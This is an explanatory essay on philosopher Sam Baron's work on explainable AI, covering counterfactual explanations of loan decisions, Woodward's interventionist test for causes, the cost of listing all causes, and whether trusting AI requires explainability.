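# Sam Baron on explainable AI and trust in machines

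## Who is Sam Baron, and what problem does Baron's work on AI address?

Sam Baron is a philosopher of science and metaphysics at the University of Melbourne, where Baron is a professor, and writes mainly about time, causation and how mathematics explains things. Baron's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate from the University of Sydney in 2012, posts at the University of Western Australia from 2014 and the Australian Catholic University from 2020, and the move to Melbourne in 2024. *Out of Time* (2022), written with Jonathan Tallant and Kristie Miller, is typical in its subject, which is whether the world could turn out to have no time in it. Baron's current fellowship project, *New Causal Foundations for Space and Time*, explores causation as a replacement for both. Artificial intelligence is a small part of Baron's work. Of the 120 scholarly works counted on the University of Melbourne's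 *Prof Samuel Baron* page, three journal articles contain Baron's argument about AI. *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (2023) examines a popular method for explaining what AI systems decide, and *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025) is about whether trust depends on such explanations. The third, *Explainable AI and stakes in medicine* (2025), is a user study written with Andrew Latham and Somogy Varga. Baron also wrote a chapter with Anna Sawyer on disagreement and AI in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Disagreement*.

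A metaphysician can contribute to explainable AI because the field uses counterfactuals, which are statements about how things would have gone if something had been different. Philosophers have argued over such statements for decades, Baron among them, for instance in work with Mark Colyvan and Ellie Ripley on explanation in mathematics. More recently, computer scientists and lawyers have used counterfactuals to explain machines' decisions.

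### Knowing the design but not the reasons

A machine-learning model takes in values for a set of variables, called input features, and returns an output. A bank's model might take an applicant's income and age, among other features, and return a credit score. Engineers choose the model's general design, which today is usually a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through weighted connections. A training procedure then sets the weights, adjusting them gradually until the outputs fit a large body of examples. The engineers can therefore describe the finished network completely and still be unable to explain why it gave one applicant a higher score than another. Such a system is opaque, meaning that nobody can explain its outputs from its inner workings, even if its general design is well known.

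Interviewed for ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), a programme of the Australian public broadcaster, Baron compares the situation to brain science. Researchers know that signals pass from neuron to neuron, and they still lack a good account of how the whole thing processes information. Opening up ChatGPT to look at its 175 billion connections would, Baron thinks, give no insight. (Baron also calls the 175 billion "neurons" and sets them against the neurons in a human brain. The figure counts connection weights, so that comparison doesn't hold.)

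The problem is worse in larger networks, but even small ones have it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a toy network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. Although the network had just a few dozen neurons and 941 weights, they found its internal state hard to convey.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle. A bank may decline to disclose its model because the model is a trade secret, or because applicants might learn to game it. But disclosure alone would not remove the opacity, because the applicant would only receive the 941 numbers, or the 175 billion.

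### What people lose without an explanation

In January 2023, Baron described how the problem affects the public in an article for The Conversation, *Philosophers have studied counterfactuals for decades*. The article uses the example of Robodebt, an automated system that calculated debts for Australians on social security and wrongly put people into debt. According to Baron, the mistake came to light only once someone had fully explained the algorithm. By then the system had already harmed people, and a royal commission followed in August 2022.

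Robodebt is a slightly odd example to use against opaque systems because, as Baron points out, its algorithm was fairly simple and could have been explained all along. The argument is that if a system people could explain did so much harm before anyone explained it, a system nobody can explain looks worse, because without explanations people cannot correct its mistakes and the injustice continues. The claim that correction requires explanations is a bit strong, since statistics over many cases can also expose a fault, and Wachter and colleagues think they are the better tool for finding systematic bias. But statistics do little to help a person contest a single decision.

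In an example Baron invented, Sara applies for a loan and the bank feeds her details into an AI system. The system returns a low score and the bank refuses her, but neither Sara nor the bank's staff know why. She can't tell whether the system made a mistake, and she has no basis for challenging the decision. The University of Melbourne's *An interventionist approach to explainable AI* describes a project Baron leads on building explanations around causes. It mentions real cases in which American systems systematically denied mortgages to Black applicants and hiring systems discriminated by gender.

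In the same article Baron writes that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation supports an individual's right to explanation. Wachter and colleagues had denied that the regulation contains a legally binding one. They thought the social and ethical value of explaining decisions survived the legal gap, and they asked what an explanation ought to do for the person on the receiving end. They set three goals, which Baron adopts:

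1. to help the person understand why the system reached its decision;
2. to give the person grounds to contest a decision that went against them;
3. to show what the person could change to get a better result from the same model in future.

Explainable AI, or XAI, refers to methods meant to help people understand why an AI system produced a given output. Some researchers study the system's internal parts, which Baron in 2023 thought was usually impossible because of the system's complexity. Others study only how its outputs vary with its inputs.

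One common technique fits a simple model that imitates the opaque one around a single case. Wachter and colleagues objected that the imitation may be arbitrarily bad for other inputs, and that such models can give widely varying estimates of which features matter. *Justifiability and AI*, from April 2026, repeats the criticism that after-the-fact approximations merely rationalise what the system has done. A counterfactual explanation avoids this problem because it reports how the original model responds to a different input, without making a simplified copy.

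### How counterfactual explanation works

In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, a loan applicant learns that the bank refused the loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have approved it if the income had been £45,000. The general form of this explanation is that the model returned output *p* because certain features had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and would have returned *p*′ if those features had had the values *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, with everything else the same.

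The idea comes from the theory of knowledge, where philosophers ask whether a person would still believe something if it were false. Wachter and colleagues treat the model's output rather like a belief. Suppose someone trusts an acquaintance for being a Capricorn, and would stop if the acquaintance turned out to be a Leo. Then the star sign explains the trust, even though it has nothing to do with honesty. We can give that explanation if we know what the believer responds to, without knowing how star signs and honesty are related in the world.

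Finding such a statement is a search. Take the applicant's data point *x*, the full list of feature values, and fix the output *y*′ that the applicant would have preferred. Leave the model's weights alone. Then look for an altered data point *x*′ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

λ · (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the altered data, and the first term grows as that output gets further from the target, *y*′. The second term is the distance between the altered data and the applicant's real data. The multiplier λ sets the weight of the first term, and the procedure raises λ in steps until the output is close enough to *y*′. The search can get stuck on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the best result. The other results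 can serve as additional explanations.

Everything then hangs on what "distance" means. Their first suggestion is to divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), and add up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of a feature is the median distance between each person's value and the feature's median in the data set.

Suppose a bank has records of five past applicants, with incomes of 40k, 50k, 60k, 70k and 100k. The middle income is 60k. The distances from it are 20k, 10k, 0, 10k and 40k, and the middle distance, or MAD, is 10k. The applicants are 28, 31, 35, 39 and 60 years old, which gives a MAD of 4 years for age. The model refuses a new applicant, and any one of three changes would reverse the result.

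| Change to the applicant's data | Income term | Age term | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5k more income | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 years younger | 0 | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2k more income and 2 years younger | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | 0.7 |

The first change is the nearest, so the bank reports that one: with 5k more income, the applicant would have got the loan.

Dividing by the MAD puts thousands of dollars and years of age on one scale, and makes a change count for less where people already differ a lot. Using the median guards against extreme values. If the applicant on 100k earned a million instead, the MAD for income would stay at 10k, but the standard deviation, the more usual measure of spread, would rise from about 21k to about 378k and make almost any change in income look trivial. Adding up the differences, rather than their squares, tends to produce solutions that alter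 only a few features, and these are easier to explain.

The law-student network shows that the choice of distance measure matters in practice. Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to differ about a student for the network to predict an average grade. Using squared differences with no scaling, and allowing race only its two valid codes, the search took one student with a prior grade average of 3.7 and proposed an average of −1.6. When they kept the same model and student but scaled each feature by its spread, the search proposed an average of 3.5 and a lower entrance-exam score.

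Baron finds that almost every version of the method includes the proximity constraint, a rule to report only the smallest input changes that alter the output. Researchers have added other constraints, such as a preference for changes that a person could make, or for a varied list over a single answer. Wachter and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the nearest change is not always the most helpful one. A useful counterfactual must also describe a possible case. Much the same search, run on systems that label pictures, finds changes that people can barely see but that still flip the label, apparently because the altered picture is no longer quite like any real image.

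### Sara's refusal in numbers

Baron's 2023 paper gives figures for Sara's case. The first row below shows her actual data. Each later row shows one of the smallest changes that would reverse the result, and a blank cell means that value stays the same.

| | Age | Income | Savings | Suburb | Marital status | Debt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sara's data | 25 | 60k | 20k | Fitzroy | single | 200k | unfavourable |
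| First change | | +4k | | | | | favourable |
| Second change | | | +4k | | | | favourable |
| Third change | −6 | | | | | | favourable |

Earning 4k more, having 4k more in savings, or being six years younger would each be enough to change the decision. The bank can then tell Sara that the decision depended on her income, savings and age, without mentioning her suburb, marital status or debt.

The list serves some of the three goals better than others. The lines on income and savings are advice she might be able to follow. The line on age is useless as advice, since she cannot change her age, but it may be just what she needs to contest the decision on the ground that age should have played no part in it.

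It is harder to judge whether the list helps Sara understand the refusal, and Baron doubted it in the article for The Conversation. The bank varied the inputs, watched the output, and found that income and score are correlated. Baron argued that explaining an event requires knowing what caused it, and a correlation does not establish the cause. So the first question in Baron's work on AI is whether a list like Sara's identifies the causes of the model's decision, and whether it includes all of them.

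The second question is about trust, which people commonly expect explanations to build. Wachter and colleagues offered their explanations partly to build trust between institutions and the people they make decisions about. The Australian government's 2024 policy on its own use of AI, which Baron discusses in the ABC interview, likewise treats explainability as a remedy for low public trust. Both assume that trust depends in some way on explanation. Baron asks whether anyone must be able to explain an AI system before people may trust it, and what trusting an AI system would amount to.

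## Do counterfactual explanations show what caused a decision?

The 2023 paper, published five months after the article for The Conversation, is more favorable to counterfactual explanations. In it, Baron argues that they always identify at least one cause of the decision. But they may leave out others, including the one an applicant most needs to know about.

The paper answers a challenge from a 2022 review of the field by Chou and colleagues. They held that explainable AI has to give people causal understanding, and that nobody had established whether counterfactual explanations do. Developers had borrowed formal tools from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, but not the account of what a cause is that comes with those tools.

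Baron thinks an explanation can satisfy an applicant without giving them genuine understanding. Baron calls this satisfaction perceived understanding, and thinks it comes too easily because people can find an explanation compelling when it is familiar or gives them a clear plan. Genuine understanding requires true beliefs about causes and the ability to draw accurate inferences from them. At a minimum, to understand why something happened, a person must correctly believe that some particular thing caused it.

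The causes here are causes of the model's output, which may be unrelated to causes in the world. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from the British healthcare AI research hub CHAI, describes a model that correctly classified a brain scan as cancerous by using the patient's eyeball. A doctor would want to know that the eyeball caused the classification, even though it did not cause the tumour.

### Woodward's test for a cause

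A counterfactual can be true without identifying a cause. If a diamond's molecules were not in a tight lattice, the diamond would not be hard, but the lattice constitutes the hardness rather than causing it. Similarly, if you had not written "a", you would not have written "party", but writing the letter does not cause you to write the word.

David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, knew about such cases. He counted a counterfactual as causal only if it connected independent events, and he judged its truth using a detailed ranking of possible worlds by how closely their laws and history resemble ours. Baron sets this account aside because philosophers generally agree that even counterfactuals that meet Lewis's restrictions do not always indicate causes. Woodward's account was designed partly to avoid the counterexamples, and it is also widely used in the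 sciences.

On Woodward's definition, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, exactly when some possible intervention on X would change Y (or the probabilities of Y's values) while all the other variables stay fixed. An intervention sets X directly to a new value. We can test whether income was a cause of Sara's refusal by trying other incomes while keeping the rest of her data the same. If any of them produces an approval, income was a cause.

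Woodward's definition holds the other variables fixed "at some value", which Baron reads as their actual values. Taken literally, the definition tests whether a feature makes a difference to the model's output for at least one possible applicant. Baron's reading tests whether it made a difference given Sara's own data, which is the better test for someone who wants to know about one decision.

Testing features one at a time would miss many causes. Keane and Smyth have argued that counterfactuals that change a single feature are rare, and that many have to change twenty or more. Baron therefore lets one of Woodward's variables stand for a group of features, so an intervention resets the whole group at once. In a second version of Sara's case, earning 4k more and being married would together reverse the decision. If neither change would reverse it alone, income and marital status are each "part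 of a cause".

Once groups of features are allowed, the method passes what Baron calls basic causal certification, a guarantee that it always identifies genuine causes. Every counterfactual explanation identifies features that change the output when they are reset and everything else stays the same. Treated as one variable, those features meet Woodward's condition. The guarantee is weak, since any procedure that finds real reversals would meet it, even one that rewrote Sara's entire application. But it answers Baron's earlier worry about correlation, because the bank runs an experiment, changing the input and running the model again, rather than looking through old records and noticing that richer applicants tended to get loans.

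The test can also expose a misleading explanation. In *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, McDonnell imagines a bank's system that rejects an applicant, supposedly because their employment contract is too short, when it would have rejected them anyway because of their ethnicity. A longer contract alone would not have changed the result, so the bank cannot truthfully offer it as a counterfactual explanation. A true counterfactual would have to change both the contract and the applicant's ethnicity, which would reveal the bias. To find that counterfactual, the search must be allowed to vary ethnicity.

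### What the nearest change leaves out

A method provides complete causal certification if it is guaranteed to always report all the causes of a decision. Counterfactual explanations don't provide this, because the proximity constraint keeps only the smallest changes.

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's income reaches 64k or their debt is zero. An applicant earns 60k and owes 200k. Either change alone would reverse the refusal, so income and debt are both causes. Wachter and colleagues' distance measure divides each change by the variable's typical spread. If the spread for income is 10k, the extra 4k has a distance of 0.4. Paying off the debt would have a smaller distance only if the spread for debt were above 500k. Otherwise, the bank reports only the income change, and the applicant doesn't learn that debt was also a cause.

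Baron claims only that this can happen. A search that returns several varied answers might well find the debt too. But a search limited to small changes isn't guaranteed to find every feature that could reverse the decision, because some might do so only at more extreme values.

The omission matters most to someone who wants to contest a decision. Baron's example is Alex, who suspects that a bank's model refused him a loan because of his race. The bank is dishonest and has designed its distance measure so that any change to race counts as larger than any change to income, savings or debt. Race then never appears among the nearest changes, although changing it would reverse the decision. The bank achieves this without altering the model or reporting anything false.

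Even a well-meaning bank can give an explanation that leaves out a cause. Developers often restrict the search for counterfactuals to changes a person could actually make, which excludes race and age. Baron notes that for protected attributes, this restriction nearly guarantees that the explanation will omit a cause.

### Baron's two lists

Baron's remedy is to give people two lists. To make the first, the bank tests every feature and every group of features with Woodward's definition, ignoring distance, and records each one that can reverse the output. In Baron's sample list for a model with six features, the first feature is a cause on its own, the second and third are parts of one cause, the fourth, fifth and sixth are parts of another, and there are no other causes. A real list could be very long, so Baron suggests a searchable database in which Alex could look up race.

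The second list contains ordinary counterfactual explanations, chosen because they are practical. Baron takes three goals from Wachter and colleagues. The first list is for understanding the decision and contesting it, and the second is for getting a better result next time. One list would struggle to do all three. For example, Sara's refusal might be reversed if she owed nothing. That counterfactual belongs in a full record of causes, but it is poor advice for someone with a debt of 200k.

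A list of causes may not be enough even for understanding. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, also want an equation describing how the features combine near the applicant's case. In their example, Mr Jones learns that he would have got a loan if his income had been $35,000 instead of $32,000. He doesn't learn whether the model responds gradually to income or ignores it until exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. Woodward holds that a full explanation needs a generalisation connecting causes to effects, and in a 2022 paper with a similar aim, Stefan Buijsman proposed replacing counterfactual explanations with ones that supply it. Baron keeps counterfactual explanations and asks only whether they identify the causes. His first list could include Mr Jones's combination of income and education, but it would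 not tell Mr Jones how much of each he needs.

The second list has a different weakness, which is that when a person changes one input in real life, others may change too. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, imagines a bank that grants a loan when income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 36,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 35,800 and a total of 215,000, which is 10,000 short. If the bank varies income alone, it will tell the applicant to earn just over 10,000 more. But a raise of 4,000 also adds 1,200 to savings, which count five times, so just over 4,000 would be enough. Good advice therefore requires a causal model of the applicant's finances, which the bank may not have.

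The nearest change may not be the one people want, either. In a pilot with 20 crowd-workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people's preferred explanations matched those chosen by proximity in only 63.81% of cases. Baron accepts that such evidence might justify replacing the standard method with another source of practical advice, but the first list would still be needed.

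### Features that do nothing

The first list includes features that the model ignores, a problem that Baron doesn't discuss. This happens because the 2023 paper never requires a group to be minimal, meaning that no smaller group within it could reverse the output.

Suppose the bank that looks only at income and debt also asks for age, savings, suburb and marital status on its form. Changing the applicant's suburb alone doesn't affect the decision, but changing suburb and income together reverses it, because changing income does. The group therefore satisfies Woodward's definition, and suburb becomes "part of a cause" even though it isn't a cause on its own. The same is true of every other feature the model ignores. Of the 63 possible groups, 48 contain income or debt and can reverse the decision, and between them they include all six features. If the form asked for race, Alex would find race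 on the list whether or not the model used it.

Baron seems to assume minimality in the sample list of causes. If the first feature is a cause on its own, then changing the first and second together can also reverse the output, yet Baron omits that pair and says there are no other causes. Without a minimality rule, the list would need 43 entries instead of three. Elsewhere, Baron departs from minimality when discussing a model whose features all depend on one another. Baron would put those features into a single group and count each one as a partial cause if changing the group reverses the output.

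The obvious repair is to list a group only if no smaller group within it can reverse the output. In the bank's case, that leaves income alone and debt alone. Computer scientists already make this distinction. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) calls any set of features whose change can alter the prediction a "weak" contrastive explanation, and drops the word "weak" only if no smaller set within it can do the same. The philosopher and computer scientist Joseph Halpern included the same requirement in a definition of actual causes, which Chockler and Halpern apply to neural networks in *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024). Under that definition, the cause and the effect must both have occurred, and some other setting of the cause must prevent the effect, if necessary with other variables held at their actual values. The cause must also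 be minimal, with "no irrelevant conjuncts".

This repair may be too strict in Alex's case, though. Suppose the model requires an income of 62k from white applicants and 64k from him, and he earns 60k. Changing his race alone would not get him the loan. Raising his income to 64k would, so income is a minimal cause, and the rule discards the pair of income and race. Halpern's definition gives the same result. This result is partly defensible, since at 60k the bank would have refused Alex whatever his race. But he would surely want to know that the bank required a higher income from him than from white applicants.

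A looser rule would apply minimality to each particular change instead of to the group. It would list a group if some change to it reverses the decision and undoing any part of that change would bring the refusal back. Changing Alex's income to 62k and also changing Alex's race passes, because neither change reverses the decision alone. A change of suburb still fails, because undoing it doesn't affect the decision. This looks like the better rule for contesting decisions.

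### The cost of leaving nothing out

Six features form 63 groups, and twenty form 1,048,575. Each group also has many possible settings. If each of six features can take ten values, there are a million possible applicants, and checking every group means running the model on all of them, which a computer could do easily. With twenty such features there are 10²⁰ possible applicants, too many to check by brute force. Baron saw this difficulty and left open whether anyone could compute the first list in practice.

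The strict minimality rule saves some work, because once a group can reverse the output, the bank can skip every larger group that contains it. In the income and debt case, this would cut the number of checks from 63 to 17. But no shortcut will be fast for every model. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) covers neural networks and tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. It proves that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no efficient algorithm can come within any bounded factor of the smallest group of features that reverses a single decision. Baron's complete list would include that smallest group, so producing the list can't be easier than finding the group.

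Researchers get around this by limiting the search or approximating the answer. The algorithms in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) work on large networks and find groups of features that can be changed, within a set distance, to reverse the output. That limit is another proximity constraint, so a list that is complete within the distance can still miss the debt. For image classifiers, Chockler and Halpern report that approximate methods come very close to the exact answer except on very convoluted inputs. An approximation may be good enough to help someone understand a decision, but it does not justify the bank telling Alex that there were no other causes.

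Another option is to use a model that is easier to search. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies neural additive models, which add up the outputs of separate small networks. It describes an exact method for finding a smallest group in one of the two settings it considers, but finding one smallest group is much easier than finding them all. For now, Baron's guarantee seems realistic for models with a few features and coarse values, which might include some loan models, but unrealistic for large networks in general.

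### Whether a model has causes at all

Buijsman (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, and now thinks that machine-learning models are mathematical objects that, strictly speaking, contain no causes. Training fits a function to data, and explanations of the model are meant to describe that function. The model is also software that can run on many different machines. Electrical events in a particular computer cause one another, but they belong to that computer and not to the model.

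The objection draws on an argument Baron made with Mark Colyvan and Ellie Ripley, that counterfactuals make sense even in pure mathematics, where nothing causes anything. An example of dependence without causation in the 2023 paper is this counterfactual: if 13 had not been prime, it would have had factors other than one and itself. If Sara's score depends on her income the way a sum depends on the numbers added, then getting a new score by changing her income doesn't show that her income caused the score.

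Buijsman still wants to keep interventions. He removes the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions for an intervention and finds that changes to a model's input can still satisfy them. But this also removes the direction of explanation. We explain outputs by inputs and not the reverse, but mathematical dependence can run both ways, and a counterfactual search starts from a desired output and works back to an input. Buijsman answers that software has an order of execution, so on any machine that runs the model, the input has to come before the output.

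Others think the network itself can be treated as a causal system. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, represents the layers and outputs as variables that depend on one another, with the input fixed from outside, and applies Pearl's methods directly. It also seems relevant that Sara is asking about an event, in which a bank's computer processed her application and returned a low score. That run of the program was a physical process with causes.

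Either way, the tests and the two lists would be the same. If Buijsman is right, Baron's reason for wanting them would need rewording, because Baron makes true beliefs about causes a condition of understanding. The condition would instead have to require true beliefs about what the output depends on. The guarantee would then cover genuine dependence instead of genuine causes, though Sara would lose little as a result.

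### The interventionist project

Baron is now trying to turn the proposal into working explanations with the psychologist Piers Howe and the computer scientist Liz Sonenberg. The Australian Research Council awarded the project AU$573,060, according to the philosophy news site Daily Nous (*Philosophers Among Recent Discovery Grant Winners*, 2025). The wider team includes Sander Beckers, whose work on advice is relevant to the second list. Other groups are also building on Woodward's ideas. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani et al. (2025) construct causal graphs that separate the features that influence a model's predictions from those merely associated with them.

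The University of Melbourne describes a plan to develop interventionist explanations and compare them with counterfactual ones in user studies. Participants recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform, will rate explanations for helpfulness, trustworthiness, informativeness and understandability. By Baron's distinction, these ratings measure perceived understanding. To measure genuine understanding, the team would also have to test participants, for example by asking which features caused the result or what the model would do with a similar applicant.

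The project has published little or nothing so far. In late November 2026, Baron's University of Melbourne profile listed the grant but no highlighted or recent publications about explainable AI.

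## What kind of trust is appropriate for an AI system?

People who want explainable AI often say that nobody should trust a system that nobody can explain. In the 2025 paper *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron replies that it depends on the kind of trust. The argument runs:

1. Some kinds of trust plausibly do require explainability.
2. Those kinds of trust are not appropriate for AI.
3. The kinds of trust that are appropriate for AI do not require explainability.
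4. So explainability is not necessary for the trust in AI that matters.

If the trust that matters is the trust that suits AI, the conclusion follows from premise 3 alone. The other two premises explain why the common view is tempting, since Baron thinks it is roughly right about trust between people. The conclusion is only about what is *necessary*, and Baron accepts that explanations often make a system easier to rely on.

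### Ladders and cat-sitters

In the ABC interview, Baron uses a ladder as an example of reliance. To rely on a ladder, you only have to be willing to climb it, expecting it to hold. Asking someone to look after your cat can involve more, because you may also expect them to feel some obligation to do it and worry that otherwise they wouldn't take the job seriously.

In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". This factor shows in how people react when things go wrong. You are disappointed if a lamp won't light, but a friend who gives away your secret has betrayed you and owes you an apology.

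Philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is, and Baron sorts their answers into two groups. Moderate accounts add an attitude or a grant of authority but require no particular motive in the thing trusted. Strong accounts require goodwill, moral commitment or something similar. The interviewer, David Rutledge, counts seven accounts in the paper. The table shows those Baron mentions in the interview, with a philosopher known for each.

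| What trust adds to reliance | Philosopher | Kind | Requires explainability? | Suits current AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No longer questioning the reliance | C. Thi Nguyen | moderate | no | yes |
| Handing over authority to decide | Philip Nickel | moderate | no | yes |
| Expecting goodwill | Annette Baier | strong | yes | no |
| Expecting a moral commitment | Katherine Hawley | strong | yes | no |
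| Expecting the other to care that you are counting on them | Karen Jones | strong | yes | no |

Baron's conclusion amounts to the claim that no row has "yes" in both of the last two columns.

### The two moderate accounts

On Nguyen's account, to trust something is to rely on it and stop asking whether you should. A climber trusts a rope in this sense when she climbs without wondering whether it will hold. Baron describes this as "reliance plus just being chill about the reliance". People can partly decide to take this attitude, because constant questioning would get in the way of using the thing. Most of us take it towards technology we can't explain, and Baron sees AI as no different in this respect. *Contextual Trust* (2023) amends Nguyen's account by tying the attitude to a particular task and context. A doctor could then trust a system to read scans at one hospital but still question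 it at another.

In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Nickel (2022) holds that a doctor trusts an AI system if she gives it authority over a decision because she predicts that it will do the job well and also thinks that it ought to, given what it is for. For example, a doctor who used to decide from experience whether a frail patient should have a certain treatment might now decide largely from a colour-coded risk score. If she uses the score only because she has no other option, she doesn't trust the system. She also doesn't trust it if she thinks well of it but gives it no authority.

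Baron compares this to giving a lawyer power of attorney. The "ought" doesn't make the machine a moral agent, though. If a car under warranty breaks down, the driver may have a complaint against the manufacturer, but the car hasn't betrayed anyone. Similarly, Nickel places the moral obligation on the people who build and deploy the system, who owe it to the doctor to make sure it works.

Nickel also gives a reason why this kind of trust doesn't need explanations. The reasons for giving a system authority are different from the explanations of its outputs. A hospital might adopt a system because it makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, or because it makes decisions on a ward more consistent, and doctors can have those reasons before the system has produced a single output to explain. (Whether a good record is reason enough is a separate dispute, in which Ning Fan opposes Baron and Robertson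 (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, replies to Fan.)

### Why strong trust needs reasons

Baier wrote in 1986 that trusting people means relying on their good will, not merely on their habits or fear. Someone who feeds your cat out of fear of you may be reliable, but relying on that fear isn't trust in Baier's sense. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) quotes Baier alongside Jones, who adds that the trusted person should be moved by the thought that you are counting on them.

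On these accounts, the cat-sitter's motive separates trust from reliance, so you need some idea of the motive to judge whether your trust is appropriate. *Justifiability and AI* distinguishes motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. There is a good normative reason to feed the cat whoever is looking after it, but strong trust depends on the sitter's motivating reason.

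Explainable AI usually provides a different sort of explanation. A complete list of the input features that caused Sara's refusal would not show whether the system meant well by her. Baron uses "explainability" more broadly here, to cover any understanding of why someone acts as they do. The premise requires this broader sense, because people trust cat-sitters even though nobody can explain a cat-sitter's decisions from the workings of the cat-sitter's brain. People learn about one another's motives from conversation and conduct.

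Baron accepts that people can have strong trust in an AI system, since trust is a state of mind and people may have whatever states of mind they like. But it is a mistake to expect a moral response from something that cannot give one. In Baron's view, the systems in general use in 2025 did not have minds, or at least not the sophisticated mental lives that moral beliefs and goodwill require. It isn't clear that many animals have goodwill either.

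In the interview, Baron presents this as a judgement about what is plausible and acknowledges that others disagree. But the argument doesn't require that AI systems have no minds. A system might have beliefs and goals but lack goodwill, and strong trust in it would still be a mistake.

Some philosophers would add another kind of trust to the table. Durán and Pozzi discuss Georg Starke and colleagues, who attribute a minimal kind of agency to AI systems and think that people can trust a system's "intentions" in a similarly weak sense. On this view, people have good reason to trust the intentions of a highly interpretable system, and less reason if the system discriminates. That comes close to a kind of trust that both suits AI and depends on explanation. However, the argument for minimal agency starts from a door key that its owner cannot take out of the lock without locking the door. If a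 key can be an agent in this sense, such agency is very different from goodwill. Also, as Durán and Pozzi describe their view, Starke and colleagues treat interpretability as a good reason for trust, not as a requirement.

Baron's verdict applies only to present systems. If a later system had goodwill, strong trust in it might be appropriate, and by Baron's first premise that trust would require an explanation. Baron accepts that people would need to understand how such a system makes its decisions before trusting it to act out of goodwill. So AI systems that were more like people would need more explaining.

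A machine's motives might also be harder to learn from its conduct than a cat-sitter's are. Nickel cites advice to AI developers that presenting a system as a humanoid or a loyal pet will help people start trusting it. A friendly manner is poor evidence of goodwill if the designers added it to win trust.

### Trusting the people behind the system

Rutledge objected to Baron that an AI system doesn't exist on its own, because people design, train, sell and use it, and that strong trust in people is appropriate. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, had already concluded that we should try to make the whole social and technical setting of AI worthy of trust, not just the system itself.

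Baron agrees that strong trust then becomes relevant, but says that we place it in the people involved. We trust designers to act in good faith and officials to be guided by moral principles, as we would with any new technology.

This saves the premise that strong trust doesn't suit AI, but it also brings back some of the demand for explanations. If strong trust requires knowing someone's reasons, then strongly trusting a bank requires knowing why it acts as it does. Alex could hardly judge whether the bank that kept race out of its explanations was acting in good faith without learning something about how its model treats race. Explainability might therefore matter for trust in the institution, even if it isn't necessary for trust in the AI. It may not be strictly necessary for trust in the institution either, since a bank could let outsiders test its model for discrimination without being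 able to explain any single decision. Such tests might reassure the public, though they would give Alex less basis for judging the bank.

Trust in the people also can't fully replace a judgement about the system. Nickel points out that good developers can produce a bad application, and bad developers a good one. Nickel suggests that a doctor trusts the developers *through* the application, a bit like a listener who forms an opinion of a composer from the music without knowing the composer's name.

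### Is moderate trust only reliance?

Many philosophers would deny that Baron's moderate trust is trust at all. Mark Ryan, one of the sceptics in Durán and Pozzi's survey, wants to drop the phrase "trustworthy AI" or replace it with "reliable AI". *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) likewise finds it unclear what trusting AI is supposed to mean beyond relying on it.

This doubt applies especially to the unquestioning attitude, which resembles what Andrea Ferrario and colleagues call "simple trust". A doctor checks a system's recommendations at first, finds after enough cases that it does well, and then stops checking. On their account, she trusts it from then on. Durán and Pozzi ask why giving up the checks should turn reliance into trust, when people rely on many things without constantly monitoring them. Baron's description of reliance in the interview strengthens this objection, because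 it includes using something without thinking about it too hard, so the unquestioning attitude adds little to reliance.

Discretionary authority clearly involves more than prediction, because the doctor thinks that the system ought to work. But Durán and Pozzi find it unclear whom or what she is trusting. If only the developers can bear that obligation, her trust may be trust in them, a possibility Nickel deliberately leaves open. So one of the moderate accounts may amount to reliance, and the other to trust in people rather than in the AI.

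There are some decent replies. A nervous climber who inspects her rope every few metres still relies on it, but differently from a climber who has stopped thinking about whether it will hold. Nguyen even thinks that an object can betray us, much as our own memory can, once we have made it part of how we think and act. Nickel observes that people already speak of trusting institutions, animals and themselves, and that these cases don't all meet the same conditions.

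Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, adds that if only agents can be trusted, it becomes hard to say that we *distrust* a machine. That would be a loss, since distrust is more than the absence of trust. For example, Durán and Pozzi point out that people neither trust nor distrust their doctor to repair their car.

The difference between relying on a system and no longer questioning it seems worth keeping, whatever we call it, because errors are more likely to get through once people stop checking. But the label affects how much Baron has shown. If the sceptics are right, the argument establishes only that people can appropriately *rely* on AI without being able to explain it, and someone who thinks real trust requires explanation could agree with that.

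### The Australian government's policy

Baron's example of the common view is the Australian government's policy on AI, which took effect on 1 September 2024. The policy's introduction describes low public trust as "a handbrake on adoption" (Australian Government 2024), and Baron reads the policy as offering explainability as the remedy.

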